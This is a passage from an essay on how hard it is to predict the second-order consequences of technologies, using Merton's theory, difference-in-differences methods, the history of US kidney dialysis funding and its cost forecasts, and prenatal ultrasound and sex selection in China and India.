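# Limits of Predicting the Second-Order Consequences of Transformative Technologies in Medicine and Society

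## What second-order consequences are and what it means to predict them

A second-order effect of a technology is a change that arises because people or institutions respond to what the technology does. The first-order effect is the direct result people introduced the technology to produce. Suppose a town's medical practice installs an online booking system because patients who phone spend twenty minutes on hold. The system works as intended and eliminates the phone queue. But booking now takes little effort, so people request appointments for colds they would not have phoned about before, and a few reserve two slots in case they miss one. The wait for an appointment grows from four days to nine, and some patients who cannot wait that long go to the hospital's emergency department. The end of the phone queue is the first-order effect, while the extra bookings, longer wait and emergency visits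 are second-order effects.

Engineers can usually test a product's first-order effects before anyone buys it, but its second-order effects depend on how thousands of people who have never used it will behave once they have it. Most claims about how advanced AI (systems that match or exceed human experts across most intellectual work) will affect employment, medicine or politics are claims about second-order effects.

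The vocabulary is about as old as the space programme. Bauer, Rosenbloom and Sharp (1969), in *Second-order consequences*, wrote on the impact of technology for a committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on space efforts and society. Two years later the economist Guy Black asked whether governments could study the effects of new techniques before adopting them. Black (1971), in *Technology Assessment*, defined second-order effects as "unwanted and unlooked-for by-products" of something done for another reason. Black's own examples do not fit that definition. Lower welfare spending is a second-order effect of a job-training programme, and officials want it and cite it in the programme's favour. A mill dam that takes water from users downstream does them harm that anyone could see coming, and the old law of riparian rights existed to deal with it. (Black counts physical side effects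 such as the lost water. The narrower sense, which requires somebody's response, covers only what the downstream users then did.)

### Intended, anticipated, harmful

Black's phrase conflates three separate questions: whether the people who acted aimed at the result, whether they expected it, and whether it hurt anyone. An unintended consequence is one they did not aim at, and an unanticipated consequence is one they did not expect. Either may be good or bad. A consequence can have any combination of these properties except being both intended and unanticipated, because people cannot aim at a result they never thought of.

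An oncologist who prescribes chemotherapy expects the patient's hair to fall out. The doctor would avoid this if possible but accepts it in order to treat the cancer. The hair loss is a harm that the doctor foresees but does not intend. A practice manager who foresaw the nine-day wait and installed the booking system anyway would be in the same position.

Social scientists have often lost the distinction between unintended and unanticipated consequences. The sociologist Robert K. Merton began the modern discussion with his 1936 essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action," which kept to the word "unanticipated." By 1968, in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he was using "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, and most later writers did the same. Critics have pointed out that readers who meet the phrase "unintended consequences" therefore assume nobody foresaw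 them, when officials may have foreseen them clearly and gone ahead because the alternative looked worse. The confusion helps those officials avoid a discussion of blame. *Unintended by Design* similarly accuses the technology industry of using the phrase to dismiss ethical and political concerns about a design.

A policy's harm can be evidence about the limits of foresight only if the policymakers did not foresee it. If they foresaw the harm and tolerated it, the case is evidence about their priorities instead. Presuming that they knew is no better than presuming that they didn't, and only a record from before the event, such as a memo, meeting minutes or a published forecast, can settle the question.

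### Merton's account of why anticipation fails

Merton confined himself to deliberate action and named five reasons why its results escape the people who take it.

- Ignorance. The medical practice has no idea how many residents are nursing minor ailments at home, because nobody has ever counted them.
- Error. The manager assumes that patients will book online at the rate at which they used to telephone, since that rate has held for years.
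- The "imperious immediacy of interest". The manager wants the complaints about the telephone to stop so badly that she does not ask what happens next.
- Basic values. People act because a value demands it and do not weigh the results. Merton took his illustration from Max Weber: Protestants who worked hard and spent little out of religious duty built up the wealth that later wore away their asceticism.
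- Predictions that change what they predict. Marx forecast growing concentration of wealth and growing misery, and Merton argued that socialist preaching helped workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described.

Research can reduce some ignorance and error, but it does much less about interest and values, which may lead people to ignore information they already have. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists complexity as a source of unintended consequences separate from ignorance. The distinction seems useful, since interacting causes often can't be looked up the way a missing fact can. In a passage quoted in Muller's *A Mertonian Toolkit*, Merton also described a difficulty in learning from precedent. Past experience is a guide only to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones, and no two cases are exactly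 alike. If the differences affect the outcome and the forecaster does not correct for them, the forecast will be wrong.

The fifth source makes it hard to judge whether a forecast was right. Muller illustrates it with bank runs. Depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton named this the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. But suppose regulators hear the same rumour and reassure depositors that their money is safe. The run never happens, and the forecast of a run appears to have been wrong. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecast may have been mistaken, or people may have heeded it. Telling these apart requires evidence that people acted on the warning and that their actions were enough to prevent the disaster.

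Merton also cautioned against working backwards from results, because an outcome that follows an action need not be its consequence. He asked how much of the spread of organised crime in the United States one could fairly attribute to Prohibition, and how much of the economic recovery of the 1930s to government measures. Purposes are as hard to establish as causes, because people revise them afterwards. His example was a rider who is thrown by his horse and then says he was simply dismounting.

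### Four parts of a forecast, and why a warning is less than a prediction

A forecast of a second-order effect can be right or wrong about its direction, size, timing and place. A forecast that online booking would raise demand for appointments would have been right about direction. Size matters because patients would grumble about a five-day wait but go elsewhere if it were nine. Timing matters because a surge in the first winter would catch the practice unprepared, while a slow rise over ten years would not. Place, meaning where in the system the effect occurs, matters because part of it fell on an emergency department across town, which had no say in the purchase and whose hospital could not have planned staffing from the direction alone.

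The direction of a change is the easiest part to predict. If up and down are equally likely, a random guess will be right half the time. Size is hard to predict even for a well-defined quantity with a long record. Black remarks, for example, that highway engineers' errors in forecasting traffic on widened roads are notorious. Black argues that where chance plays a part, a forecaster has to give the whole range of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

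A warning that came true is weak evidence of foresight, because after a technology has gone wrong, somebody who warned of it can nearly always be found. Black's proposal for technology assessment recommends that an assessment group act as a "wide open receptor", collecting every suggested effect from anyone willing to offer one, and then screen the suggestions, since many will turn out to be spurious. This is a sensible way to find effects to watch for, but the unscreened list is almost certain to include some effect that later happens. If twenty people each warn of a different effect, and each effect independently has a one-in-ten chance of happening, the chance that at least one warning comes true is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A historian who starts from the effect that happened will find the person who warned of it and will not look for the other nineteen.

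Most warnings also say only that something *could* happen, which no outcome can contradict. A prediction must give at least a direction, and preferably a size, a date and a probability, so that events can prove it wrong. Each prediction has to be judged along with the same author's other predictions. Warnings are still useful because they show that people could have thought of an effect, which matters when assigning responsibility. They also come early, when, as David Collingridge observed in 1980, a technology is easiest to change but its effects are hardest to know.

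### Difference-in-differences

Merton asked how much of what happened after Prohibition began was due to it. Economists now often approach this kind of question with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places more exposed to an event with the change in places less exposed. Suppose two regions have equal populations, but only practices in the northern one install online booking. Hospitals in both regions count emergency visits per 1,000 residents in the year before and the year after.

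| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (online booking) | 200 | 260 | +60 |
| South (no online booking) | 180 | 210 | +30 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +30 |

Looking at the north alone, one would blame the booking system for 60 extra visits. Comparing the two regions in the second year would give 50, though the north was already 20 higher before anything changed. The method subtracts the south's change from the north's:

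effect = (260 − 200) − (210 − 180) = 30.

The south's rise of 30 is used as an estimate of the rise the north would have had anyway, from causes such as a bad influenza season or an ageing population.

That substitution relies on an assumption called "parallel trends." As Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) state it in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the event. The levels may differ by any amount. If a northern factory closed in the same year and its former workers' poor health would have added 15 visits even without online booking, the true effect of online booking is 15 visits, but the method gives 30. Baker and colleagues point out that governments usually choose deliberately which places adopt a policy, so the trends are not guaranteed to match.

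Two further conditions are especially important for second-order effects because both concern how people respond. First, people must not change their behaviour in anticipation of the event, because the "before" figure would then include part of their response. Second, the event must not affect the comparison group. Suppose 5 of the 30 extra visits at southern hospitals came from northerners who had crossed the boundary to avoid a crowded department. Northern residents then made 65 extra visits and southern residents made 25, so the effect is 40 visits rather than the 30 given in the table.

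The difference-in-differences method is older than its name. In May 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis introduced handwashing with a chlorine solution in one of the two maternity clinics of the Vienna General Hospital, where doctors and students came to deliveries from the dissecting room. Deaths in that clinic fell from 11.4 per cent of births in 1846 to 1.27 per cent in 1848, according to yearly figures reproduced in *Difference-in-Differences* (Jakiela, 2026). In the other clinic they fell from 2.7 to 1.33 per cent. The difference between the two falls is about 8.8 percentage points. Using 1845 as the baseline, when the first clinic's death rate was lower, reduces the difference to 4.8 points but does not change its direction.

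Researchers usually defend parallel trends by showing that the two groups moved together before the event. This helps, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) notes that trends can run side by side for years and then diverge for an unrelated reason. The result also depends on how researchers weight the data. As a teaching example, Baker and colleagues use the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They compare adult death rates in counties whose states expanded it with rates in counties whose states did not. When they count every county equally, which estimates the effect for the average county, they find 0.1 more deaths per 100,000 adults. When they weight counties by population, which estimates the effect for the average adult, they find 2.6 fewer, with a margin of error that just includes zero.

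Around 2020, researchers raised a more technical worry about studies in which places adopt a policy at different dates. In these studies, the standard regression can give some effects a negative weight, so a policy that helps everywhere can appear to do harm. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-run 1,430 such results from 116 economics papers with newer estimators that avoid this problem. The sign flipped in 12 to 15 per cent of comparisons, but in only 3 to 4 per cent did it flip and the old and new estimates also differ by a statistically significant amount. This is fairly reassuring about the weighting problem, but it does not test the parallel trends assumption, which the old and new estimators share.

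Many technologies reach a whole country at once, leaving no region without them for comparison. Researchers then rank places by how exposed they were beforehand and test whether the outcome changed more where exposure was greater. If online booking arrived everywhere in the same month, they might compare towns that had long telephone queues with towns that had short ones. This comparison measures only the extra effect in the more exposed places. If online booking added 10 visits per 1,000 residents in every town and another 20 where queues had been long, the estimate would be 20, because the subtraction removes the 10 common to all towns.

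## Kidney dialysis: rationing, a federal entitlement and an accurate cost forecast

Kidneys remove waste and excess fluid from the blood. Without treatment, a person whose kidneys have permanently failed dies within days or weeks. In dialysis, blood flows through a machine along one side of a membrane, waste and excess fluid pass into a liquid on the other side, and the cleaned blood returns to the patient. Willem Kolff built the first effective machine in the Netherlands during the German occupation. His first sixteen patients died, and the seventeenth survived, according to *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement* (Rettig, 1991).

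For years afterwards, doctors could use the machine only for short-term treatment. Sanford explains in *What Scribner Wrought* that each connection required surgery that destroyed an artery and a vein, so a patient could have only a few treatments. That was enough for someone whose kidneys would recover, for instance after a poisoning, but not for someone with permanent kidney failure.

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington in Seattle, found a way to use the same two blood vessels repeatedly for dialysis. His shunt was a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm and joined an artery to a vein. For each treatment, staff connected the dialysis machine to the tube. On 9 March a surgeon stitched one into the forearm of Clyde Shields, a 39-year-old machinist who was close to death. Shields lived another eleven years.

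Scribner's shunt worked as designed, and its success created a shortage of dialysis machines. A patient with temporary kidney failure needed a machine for only a few days, but a patient with a shunt needed one for two nights a week for life. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center, which opened in January 1962, had three machines and could treat about nine people. Once it was full, a new patient could usually start only after an existing patient died, so better care for existing patients meant a longer wait for new ones.

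### The Seattle committee

Hospitals knew how to decide whether a treatment suited a patient, but they had no procedure for deciding which of several suitable patients should live. The Seattle doctors thought the choice should not be theirs alone, so the county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous residents to make it: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. An article about their work in *LIFE* magazine (Alexander, 1962) made them famous as the "Life or Death Committee".

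Doctors first screened out anyone who was medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. They also advised the committee to reject everyone over 45, because older patients tended to develop other serious illnesses, and to reject all children, partly because taking a child would mean turning away somebody's parent. The committee added a rule that candidates must live in Washington State, whose taxpayers had supported the research. According to one of the doctors who briefed them, the members had no guidelines ("We really dumped it on them"). They weighed the remaining candidates' age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and "future potential".

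Alexander reconstructed one of the committee's meetings from the members' memories. They had five candidates for two places. A housewife from Walla Walla, across the state, could not afford to move her family to Seattle. A chemist and an accountant had the best education. The surgeon took a small businessman's church work as a sign of moral strength, and the labour leader argued that a widow with three children would remarry more easily than a widow with six. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker who had six children. The lawyer who chaired the committee told Alexander that the members had soon found it "useless to try to anticipate our problems".

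Money also limited access. In 1965 an NBC television documentary reported that the centre expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. One small town raised the full $30,000 for a young milkman, while a war veteran withdrew his application because he did not want his neighbours' charity. In a 1967 law review article quoted by Sanford, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of measuring human worth by middle-class suburban values. They wrote, "The Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." They accepted that broad discretion might have been acceptable while dialysis was experimental, but argued that justice required an open and fair procedure once it was an established treatment.

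In *Magic moments*, Northwest Kidney Centers says this controversy helped give rise to modern bioethics, and that many health historians agree. The organisation is the Seattle centre's successor, so it has an interest in the story. Bioethics also grew out of scandals over experiments on human subjects, so the committee was probably one of several causes. The committee contributed by making the allocation of scarce treatment a public question, which lawyers and journalists felt as entitled as doctors to discuss.

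### How kidney failure came under Medicare

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that Congress created in 1965, at first covered only people aged 65 and over, but almost everyone on dialysis was younger. Their treatment depended on federal grants, veterans' hospitals, state programmes and local fund-raising. Even so, the number of patients grew from fewer than 1,000 around 1967 to about 10,000 in 1972. *Fifty Years of a National Program for the Treatment of Kidney Failure* (Erickson, Worsley and Winkelmayer, 2022) reports that members introduced a bill to expand federal funding in every Congress between 1965 and 1972.

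A popular account credits the federal entitlement to Shep Glazer, a patient who underwent dialysis before a House committee in November 1971. Rettig, who brought the main participants together in 1989 and checked their memories against documents, calls this a myth. The session ended after perhaps five minutes, when Glazer's heart went into a dangerous rhythm and the doctor clamped the lines. The few members present were thinking about national health insurance, and a committee aide recalled that the parent of a child with haemophilia had impressed them far more.

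Three other circumstances mattered more in Rettig's account. Congress was already extending Medicare to disabled people under 65, so the law could deem kidney patients disabled. Russell Long, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, had long wanted insurance against catastrophic medical bills, and James Mongan, a doctor on the committee's staff, suggested covering kidney failure as a pilot. Finally, nearly everyone involved expected national health insurance within a few years, so the unfairness of favouring one disease looked temporary. That insurance did not come, and kidney patients kept an entitlement that people with other expensive diseases lacked.

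Senator Vance Hartke proposed the amendment on the Senate floor on Saturday 30 September 1972. No committee had held a hearing on it. After about half an hour of debate, the Senate passed it by 52 votes to 3, with 45 senators absent. Two weeks later, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to it after a brief discussion, and President Nixon signed it on 30 October as Section 299I of the Social Security Amendments. The provision covered more than 90 per cent of the population from 1 July 1973. Rettig (1976), in *Valuing Lives*, contrasted the decade-long policy debate with the very limited discussion that ended it.

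Congress also overlooked work the government had already paid for. In a 1967 report to the Bureau of the Budget, an expert committee led by the kidney specialist Carl Gottschalk had recommended an entitlement much like the one that passed. The report circulated among doctors, but the congressional staff who handled the 1972 bill did not know it existed, although a little research would have uncovered it.

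### What the supporters expected

Hartke said in his speech that 55,000 Americans had chronic kidney disease and that 20,000 to 25,000 of them were prime candidates for dialysis or a similar treatment. He put the cost of a year of dialysis at $22,000 to $25,000 in a hospital and $17,000 to $20,000 in a centre linked to one. Home dialysis cost $19,000 in the first year and about $5,000 a year after that. He expected these costs to keep falling as the technology improved. He also said that 60 per cent of dialysis patients could return to work after retraining, and that most of the other 40 per cent needed no retraining.

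He gave a preliminary estimate that the whole programme would cost about $75 million in the first full year and $250 million a year by the end of the fourth. Later in the same speech he put the cost at $90 million to $110 million "each year", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier estimate that it would more than triple. Most of his information came from the National Kidney Foundation, a charity that was lobbying for the amendment. The foundation got its low figures for dialysis costs from Scribner, who was promoting home treatment, and its figures for falling transplant costs from an enthusiastic transplant surgeon.

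Government actuaries made a separate estimate. Mongan telephoned Gordon Trapnell of the Social Security Administration on the Thursday evening before the vote, and Trapnell, who had not heard of the disease before that week, answered on Friday afternoon. He estimated a first-year cost of between $100 million and $500 million and expected it to reach several times that in later years. In early October his office prepared detailed figures for the final negotiations but did not publish them widely, and the public knew only Hartke's numbers.

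### Scoring the cost estimate

The programme soon became a standard example of a government promise whose cost officials had grossly underestimated, though the dates alone give some reason to doubt this. In 2010 Sanford still described its "unexpectedly high costs" as a cautionary tale. On 11 January 1973, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that the programme faced millions in excess costs, but Medicare did not begin to pay for anyone under it until almost six months later, so there was no spending yet to compare with a forecast. Health officials in the Nixon administration, who distrusted the actuaries' agency and its ties to a Democratic Congress, had produced new estimates higher than Hartke's.

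Two decades later, Medicare's chief actuary, Guy King, compared the forecast with actual spending. The table comes from his *Original vs. actual results* (1994).

| Fiscal year | Original estimate ($ million) | Actual spending ($ million) | Actual ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 98 | 99 | 1.01 |
| 1975 | 152 | 187 | 1.23 |
| 1976 | 190 | 236 | 1.24 |
| 1977 | 242 | 267 | 1.10 |
| 1980 | 481 | 488 | 1.01 |
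| 1985 | 1,293 | 1,094 | 0.85 |
| 1990 | 2,326 | 1,861 | 0.80 |

Over the first four years Medicare spent $789 million, 16 per cent more than the estimate of $682 million. This is a good result for a new programme that, by King's account, the actuaries had costed from scratch in less than three days. King, who was a junior actuary in 1972, also recalls that critics at the time attacked the estimates for being too *high* and accused his colleagues of producing politically motivated figures that would lead to deaths.

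By the same measure, Hartke's cost forecasts were more accurate than their reputation suggests. He forecast $75 million for the first year, which was about a quarter too low, and $250 million for the fourth, which was within 7 per cent of the $267 million Medicare spent in 1977.

All these ratios depend on which patients one counts. King's table covers only people who qualified for Medicare through kidney failure alone, and leaves out kidney patients already entitled to it because of age or another disability. The Institute of Medicine's *Kidney Failure and the Federal Government* (1991) reports that Medicare spent $229 million on all kidney patients in 1974. That is 2.3 times the estimate of $98 million, and King partly blames such comparisons for the story that the cost was grossly underestimated.

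King is right that a forecast should be judged only on the group it described. He says that other estimates for the 1972 law already included the cost of treating the remaining patients, and that the estimate for disabled people was not too low either. He does not make the same check for the elderly. Rettig argues that few people over 65 were on dialysis in 1972, and that no estimate included the additional elderly patients doctors would treat as clinics multiplied. If Rettig is right, the forecast was accurate for the group in the table but left out a cost that the new law was bound to increase.

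The last three rows of the table are weaker evidence than the first four, because in 1972 the actuaries projected beyond five years only for the part of Medicare that pays for hospital stays. King estimated the other part, which pays for doctors and outpatient care, by assuming that its ratio to hospital costs would stay the same as in the early years. The missing part was large, since by 1988 outpatient and doctors' services made up about 63 per cent of Medicare's spending on kidney patients.

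King acknowledges that Congress also cut payments to providers during the 1980s, which lowered the actual figures for 1985 and 1990. No actuary in 1972 could have known about those cuts. If they reduced 1990 spending by 20 per cent, the estimate would have been almost exactly right without them, and if they reduced it by more, the estimate would have been too low. King was also defending his own office against a familiar accusation. Rettig's history cannot be used to confirm the column of original estimates, because his copy of Trapnell's memorandum was missing the attachments that listed them.

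The early rows are still enough to reject the charge of gross underestimation for the group the actuaries were asked about. They do not show that anyone foresaw how the programme would work, because errors within an accurate total can cancel out. Rettig's *End-Stage Renal Disease and the "Cost" of Medical Technology* (1977) found after only four years that few patients had moved to home dialysis and that technical advances had not lowered costs. Medicare did, however, control the price it paid. It held the rate for an outpatient session at $138 for the programme's first decade, with no adjustment for inflation, and then reduced it. The Institute of Medicine calculated that inflation-adjusted spending rose more slowly than the number of patients.

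### Older patients, clinics and chains

The number of patients kept rising long after the backlog of 1972 had cleared. The programme started with about 10,000 people in 1973 and had more than 150,000 by the time the Institute of Medicine reported in 1991. At the end of 1996, nearly 284,000 Americans were being treated for permanent kidney failure, including those living with a transplant. The American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure* (2026), using national data up to 2023, gives a total of 830,910 on the same basis, including 557,869 people on dialysis.

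The entitlement fairly clearly contributed to this growth, but how much is uncertain because the law took effect across the whole country on one day, leaving no region without it for comparison. Treatment had already grown about tenfold in the five years before the law, and Rettig believes that some public help for kidney patients would have come anyway. But growth on this scale would have needed somebody to pay. In the NBC documentary, a husband who earned $4,000 a year learned that his wife's treatment would cost $10,000.

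The patients also changed. In 1973 doctors usually regarded diabetes as a reason not to offer dialysis, but diabetics made up 21 per cent of new patients by 1978 and 35 per cent by 1988. Over the same decade the elderly share of new patients rose from 24 to 38 per cent. The law called for review boards to screen patients for suitability, but doctors' idea of a suitable patient widened once money no longer limited the number of places. MedPAC's *Outpatient dialysis services* (2026), a chapter in the yearly report of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, shows that 59 per cent of dialysis patients in traditional Medicare in 2024 were 65 or older and only 10 per cent were under 45, the Seattle committee's age limit.

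This helps to explain why the forecast about work was so wrong. The American Kidney Fund, a charity, says that more than 80 per cent of people on dialysis cannot work. Hartke had described the patients of 1972, many of whom had received dialysis only after somebody judged them young, stable and otherwise healthy. In Seattle the committee had also looked at patients' employment records. The prospects of patients selected this way were a poor guide to those of the people doctors would treat once selection stopped.

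The hope of low costs had depended on home dialysis, but only a minority of patients came to use it. Elderly patients with diabetes and heart disease are less able to run a machine at home than the young workers of the early 1960s, so the change in who received treatment probably made home dialysis less common. MedPAC puts the share of patients treated at home at 9 per cent in 2011. It had doubled to 18 per cent by 2024, partly under a federal scheme that rewarded some clinics for moving patients home and penalised others for failing to.

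The expectations that Rettig records from 1972 concern costs, patients and jobs, but not who would own the clinics. A commercial dialysis company, National Medical Care, had already split off from a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. The entitlement gave such companies a reliable payer and a stream of patients who needed treatment three times a week for life. When Medicare let inflation erode its fixed payment, small independent clinics struggled to cover their costs, and many sold to chains. In 2024 the country had 7,605 dialysis facilities. About 90 per cent were for-profit, and DaVita and Fresenius owned about three-quarters of the total. Many clinics are joint ventures between a dialysis company and local kidney doctors. MedPAC reports concern that doctors who share in a clinic's profits may let that influence the care they choose, and clinics do not have to tell patients who owns them.

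## Prenatal ultrasound and the shortage of girls

A diagnostic ultrasound scanner sends pulses of high-frequency sound into a pregnant woman's abdomen and builds a picture from the echoes. Doctors wanted the picture to estimate the age of the fetus, find twins, locate the placenta and look for malformations. From about the sixteenth week, the same scanner can also show, without any modification, whether the fetus is male or female, and by the twentieth week the operator is rarely wrong.

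Without sex selection, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. This ratio began to rise in China in the early 1980s and in South Korea a few years later, and it also rose in much of India. Many parents who learned they were expecting a girl chose abortion.

Cheap ultrasound scans led to a shortage of girls only where other conditions also held. One was a preference for sons. In much of East and South Asia, a son supported his parents in old age and carried on the family name, while a daughter left to join her husband's family. Another was access to abortion. China's government provided subsidised abortions in its own clinics and gave women paid leave afterwards, and India had legalised abortion before the machines arrived.

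The remaining condition was small families, which are more likely to have no son. At the natural sex ratio, a couple with six children has a 1.4 per cent chance of having no son. The chance is 12 per cent with three children, 24 per cent with two and 49 per cent with one. Babiarz, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *Population sex imbalance in China before the One-Child Policy* that fertility in rural China fell from 6.4 children per woman in 1970 to about 3 in 1979. As families shrank, fewer couples could rely on chance to have a son.

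### Forecasts from 1968 to 1975

Scientists and journalists were discussing the danger well before any of this happened. In August 1968, after researchers had identified the sex of rabbit embryos, *Science News* warned of "imbalances, even fads" if the procedure could be extended to people. That same year, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni discussed the subject in the journal *Science*, while laboratories were trying to separate sperm that produce boys from those that produce girls.

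*Sex Preselection Not Yet Practical*, Rinehart's 1975 review for family planning programmes, gives a conditional version of Etzioni's forecast. If the sex ratio in the United States shifted by as little as seven per cent, to about 121 boys per 100 girls, Americans would marry later, more men would never marry, prostitution and crime would increase, and cultural activity would decline. *Sexing Babies*, in the American magazine Reason, quotes a blunter version, in which sex selection "will cause a severe imbalance of the sexes" and millions of men would "soon" suffer for it.

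The demographers Charles Westoff and Ronald Rindfuss, also writing in *Science*, made a milder forecast for the United States in 1974, based on the preferences married women reported. Many wanted a boy first and then a girl, so they expected a reliable way of choosing a child's sex before conception to produce a surplus of boys for a few years, then a surplus of girls, and then a ratio close to normal.

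Etzioni was wrong about where the imbalance would occur. The American ratio was still 104.8 in 2003, according to the President's Council on Bioethics' staff paper *Ethical Aspects of Sex Control* (2003). American clinics did offer sperm sorting, but patients were trying to have a girl in 77 per cent of the more than 3,000 cycles they requested from its main provider. Westoff and Rindfuss were right that no lasting imbalance would follow. The temporary surplus of boys they predicted never appeared either, but so few Americans used any method of sex selection that their forecast has not really been tested.

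The sex ratio at birth did change in one part of the American population. Population Reference Bureau's *Sex Ratio at Birth Deteriorating Among Asian Immigrants in the United States* (2008) describes census research on US-born children in Chinese, Korean and Indian families. After one daughter, the ratio for the next child was 117 boys per 100 girls, and after two daughters it was 151. These families lived under the same laws and used the same hospitals as their neighbours, which suggests that the ratio did not change among most other Americans because they did not share the preference for sons.

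Etzioni's number fits China far better than the United States, but only by luck, since he was writing about American society. Estimates of the Chinese ratio in the mid-2000s run from 118 to 121. His "soon" is too vague to score, but the Asian ratios began to climb about fifteen years after he wrote. Postgate, another writer Rinehart quotes, was thinking mainly of developing countries, so he came closer on location, though he also speculated that women would lose the freedom to work or travel alone and that some societies would accept polyandry.

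Rinehart's own prediction, that selective abortion was unlikely to become popular, was the most clearly wrong. The review contained almost all the facts that would later matter. It named abortion after a test of fetal sex as the only method of sex selection that worked. It cited a 1971 survey in which 53 per cent of South Korean women said they would go on having children until they had a son, and it described the posters urging Koreans to stop at two. The review's reason was that doctors could learn the sex of a fetus only by drawing fluid from the womb with a needle, after the sixteenth week, and an abortion that late was expensive and somewhat risky.

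Ultrasound required no needle and eliminated most of the cost of the test. It did not make the abortion much earlier, because in the 1980s a scan could not show the sex any sooner than amniocentesis could. Millions of parents accepted a late abortion, the obstacle that Rinehart had thought decisive. Rinehart also cited a survey in which only five per cent of American doctors said they would perform the test for sex selection, but this was a poor guide to what doctors in Seoul or Delhi would do.

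It is harder to judge the prediction of social disorder. According to *Reason*, the political scientists Valerie Hudson and Andrea den Boer predicted in a book that China's 30 million single men would threaten world peace by 2020. No conflict fitting that description had occurred by then. Fieldwork in China up to 2011 found that surplus men were depressed and withdrawn, and that crime was no higher where they were numerous. However, the economist Lena Edlund and colleagues linked rising numbers of surplus young men to crime.

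### The arrival of machines in Chinese counties

China made its first ultrasound machine of this kind in 1979, the year the one-child policy began. The national ratio of boys to girls rose afterwards, but nobody could tell from the national figures alone how much of the rise was due to the machines and how much to the policy. Chen, Li and Meng (2013), in *Prenatal Sex Selection and Missing Girls in China*, separated the two effects by finding out when each county got its first machine.

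The researchers learned when counties acquired ultrasound machines from local gazetteers, the official histories in which county governments record their achievements. In Tianzhen County, for example, the county hospital bought a scanner in 1989. The researchers collected such dates for 1,572 counties and matched them to a national survey of June 1992 that recorded women's pregnancies and the sex of each child. They then used a difference-in-differences method to compare the share of boys in counties that had just acquired a machine with the share in counties still without one.

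In results presented in 2010, Chen and colleagues found that having an ultrasound machine in the county hardly changed the sex ratio of first births. It raised the chance that a second child was a boy by 1.3 percentage points, and the chance for a third or later child by 2.4 points. The effect was much larger among parents who had no son. For second births, it was 4.8 points greater in families with a first-born daughter than in families with a first-born son. Boys make up 51.2 per cent of births at the natural ratio of 105 boys per 100 girls, and adding 4.8 points to that share would raise the ratio to about 127.

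Two checks support the conclusion that ultrasound machines caused the rise in the share of boys. The share did not rise in the year before a machine arrived, which it would have done if counties had bought machines in response to an existing trend. The effect was also strongest where officials enforced the birth limits most strictly. Where enforcement was weak, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero.

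*Prenatal Sex Selection and Missing Girls in China* estimates that local access to ultrasound explains roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the increase in the sex imbalance since the early 1980s. The evidence is fairly strong, but counties got their machines in different years, so the regressions are open to the weighting problem that Hull examined. The survey also ended in 1992, before the sex ratio peaked.

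Ultrasound may also explain some of the other half, because women in counties without a machine could travel to one that had it, which would make the estimate too low. But Chinese parents were also selecting for sons before ultrasound was available. Babiarz and colleagues found that among third and later births in the 1970s to couples with no surviving son, the ratio reached 115 to 121 boys per 100 girls. They calculate that 840,000 to 1.1 million girls were missing from the decade's births. They tested for hidden daughters and adoptions, found that neither explained the gap, and concluded that parents were killing or fatally neglecting newborn girls. If families kept shrinking in the 1980s, the pressure to select sons would have grown even without ultrasound.

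Researchers have proposed other causes. *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* (Almond, Li and Zhang, 2013) examined the rural land reform of the same period. Parents who broke the birth limits had reason not to register a daughter, which raises the recorded ratio of boys to girls. The economist Emily Oster suggested in 2005 that hepatitis B infection in parents produced more boys, but withdrew the idea in 2008 after further work. Ultrasound had the most effect where the birth limits were strict, so many of the missing girls would have been born if either had been absent. The shares attributed to the remaining causes therefore should not be expected to add up to 100 per cent.

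### Mothers, and the girls who were born

In *The Impact of Ultrasound Technology on the Status of Women in China*, Ebenstein, Li and Meng (2013) also used the county dates to study the women who used the machines. They reasoned that ultrasound could let a woman under pressure to produce a son stop having children sooner. Among women whose first child was a daughter, access to ultrasound during the second pregnancy was associated with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in the chance of having a third child. It was also associated with a rise of 0.74 percentage points in the chance of working outside farming and the home, from a base of 13.4 per cent.

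In a smaller survey from 1993, women with access to ultrasound had 0.31 fewer children on average. They also had more say in their households, as measured by who decided whether to buy goods such as washing machines. Suicide accounted for an average of 21.1 per cent of deaths among women aged 20 to 40, but the share was 3.4 percentage points lower where ultrasound had been available when they turned twenty. The figures for men barely changed.

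The fertility result is the firmest of these findings. The suicide result comes from comparing only 138 places, and the data were too sparse to control for lasting differences between counties. Ebenstein and colleagues acknowledge that richer and more urban places tended to get machines first, and that officials distributed some machines to help enforce the one-child policy. Either could produce smaller families and better jobs without sex selection. The researchers do not weigh the gains to living women against the girls who were never born.

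In *On the Quantity and Quality of Girls*, Anukriti, Bhalotra and Tam (2016) studied what happened to daughters in India after birth. India imported ultrasound scanners after tariff cuts in the mid-1980s, and scanners became common once Indian firms began making them in the 1990s. Because these changes affected the whole country, the researchers compared families by the sex of the first child, which is close to random. Couples whose first child was a girl had much more reason to use sex selection in later pregnancies.

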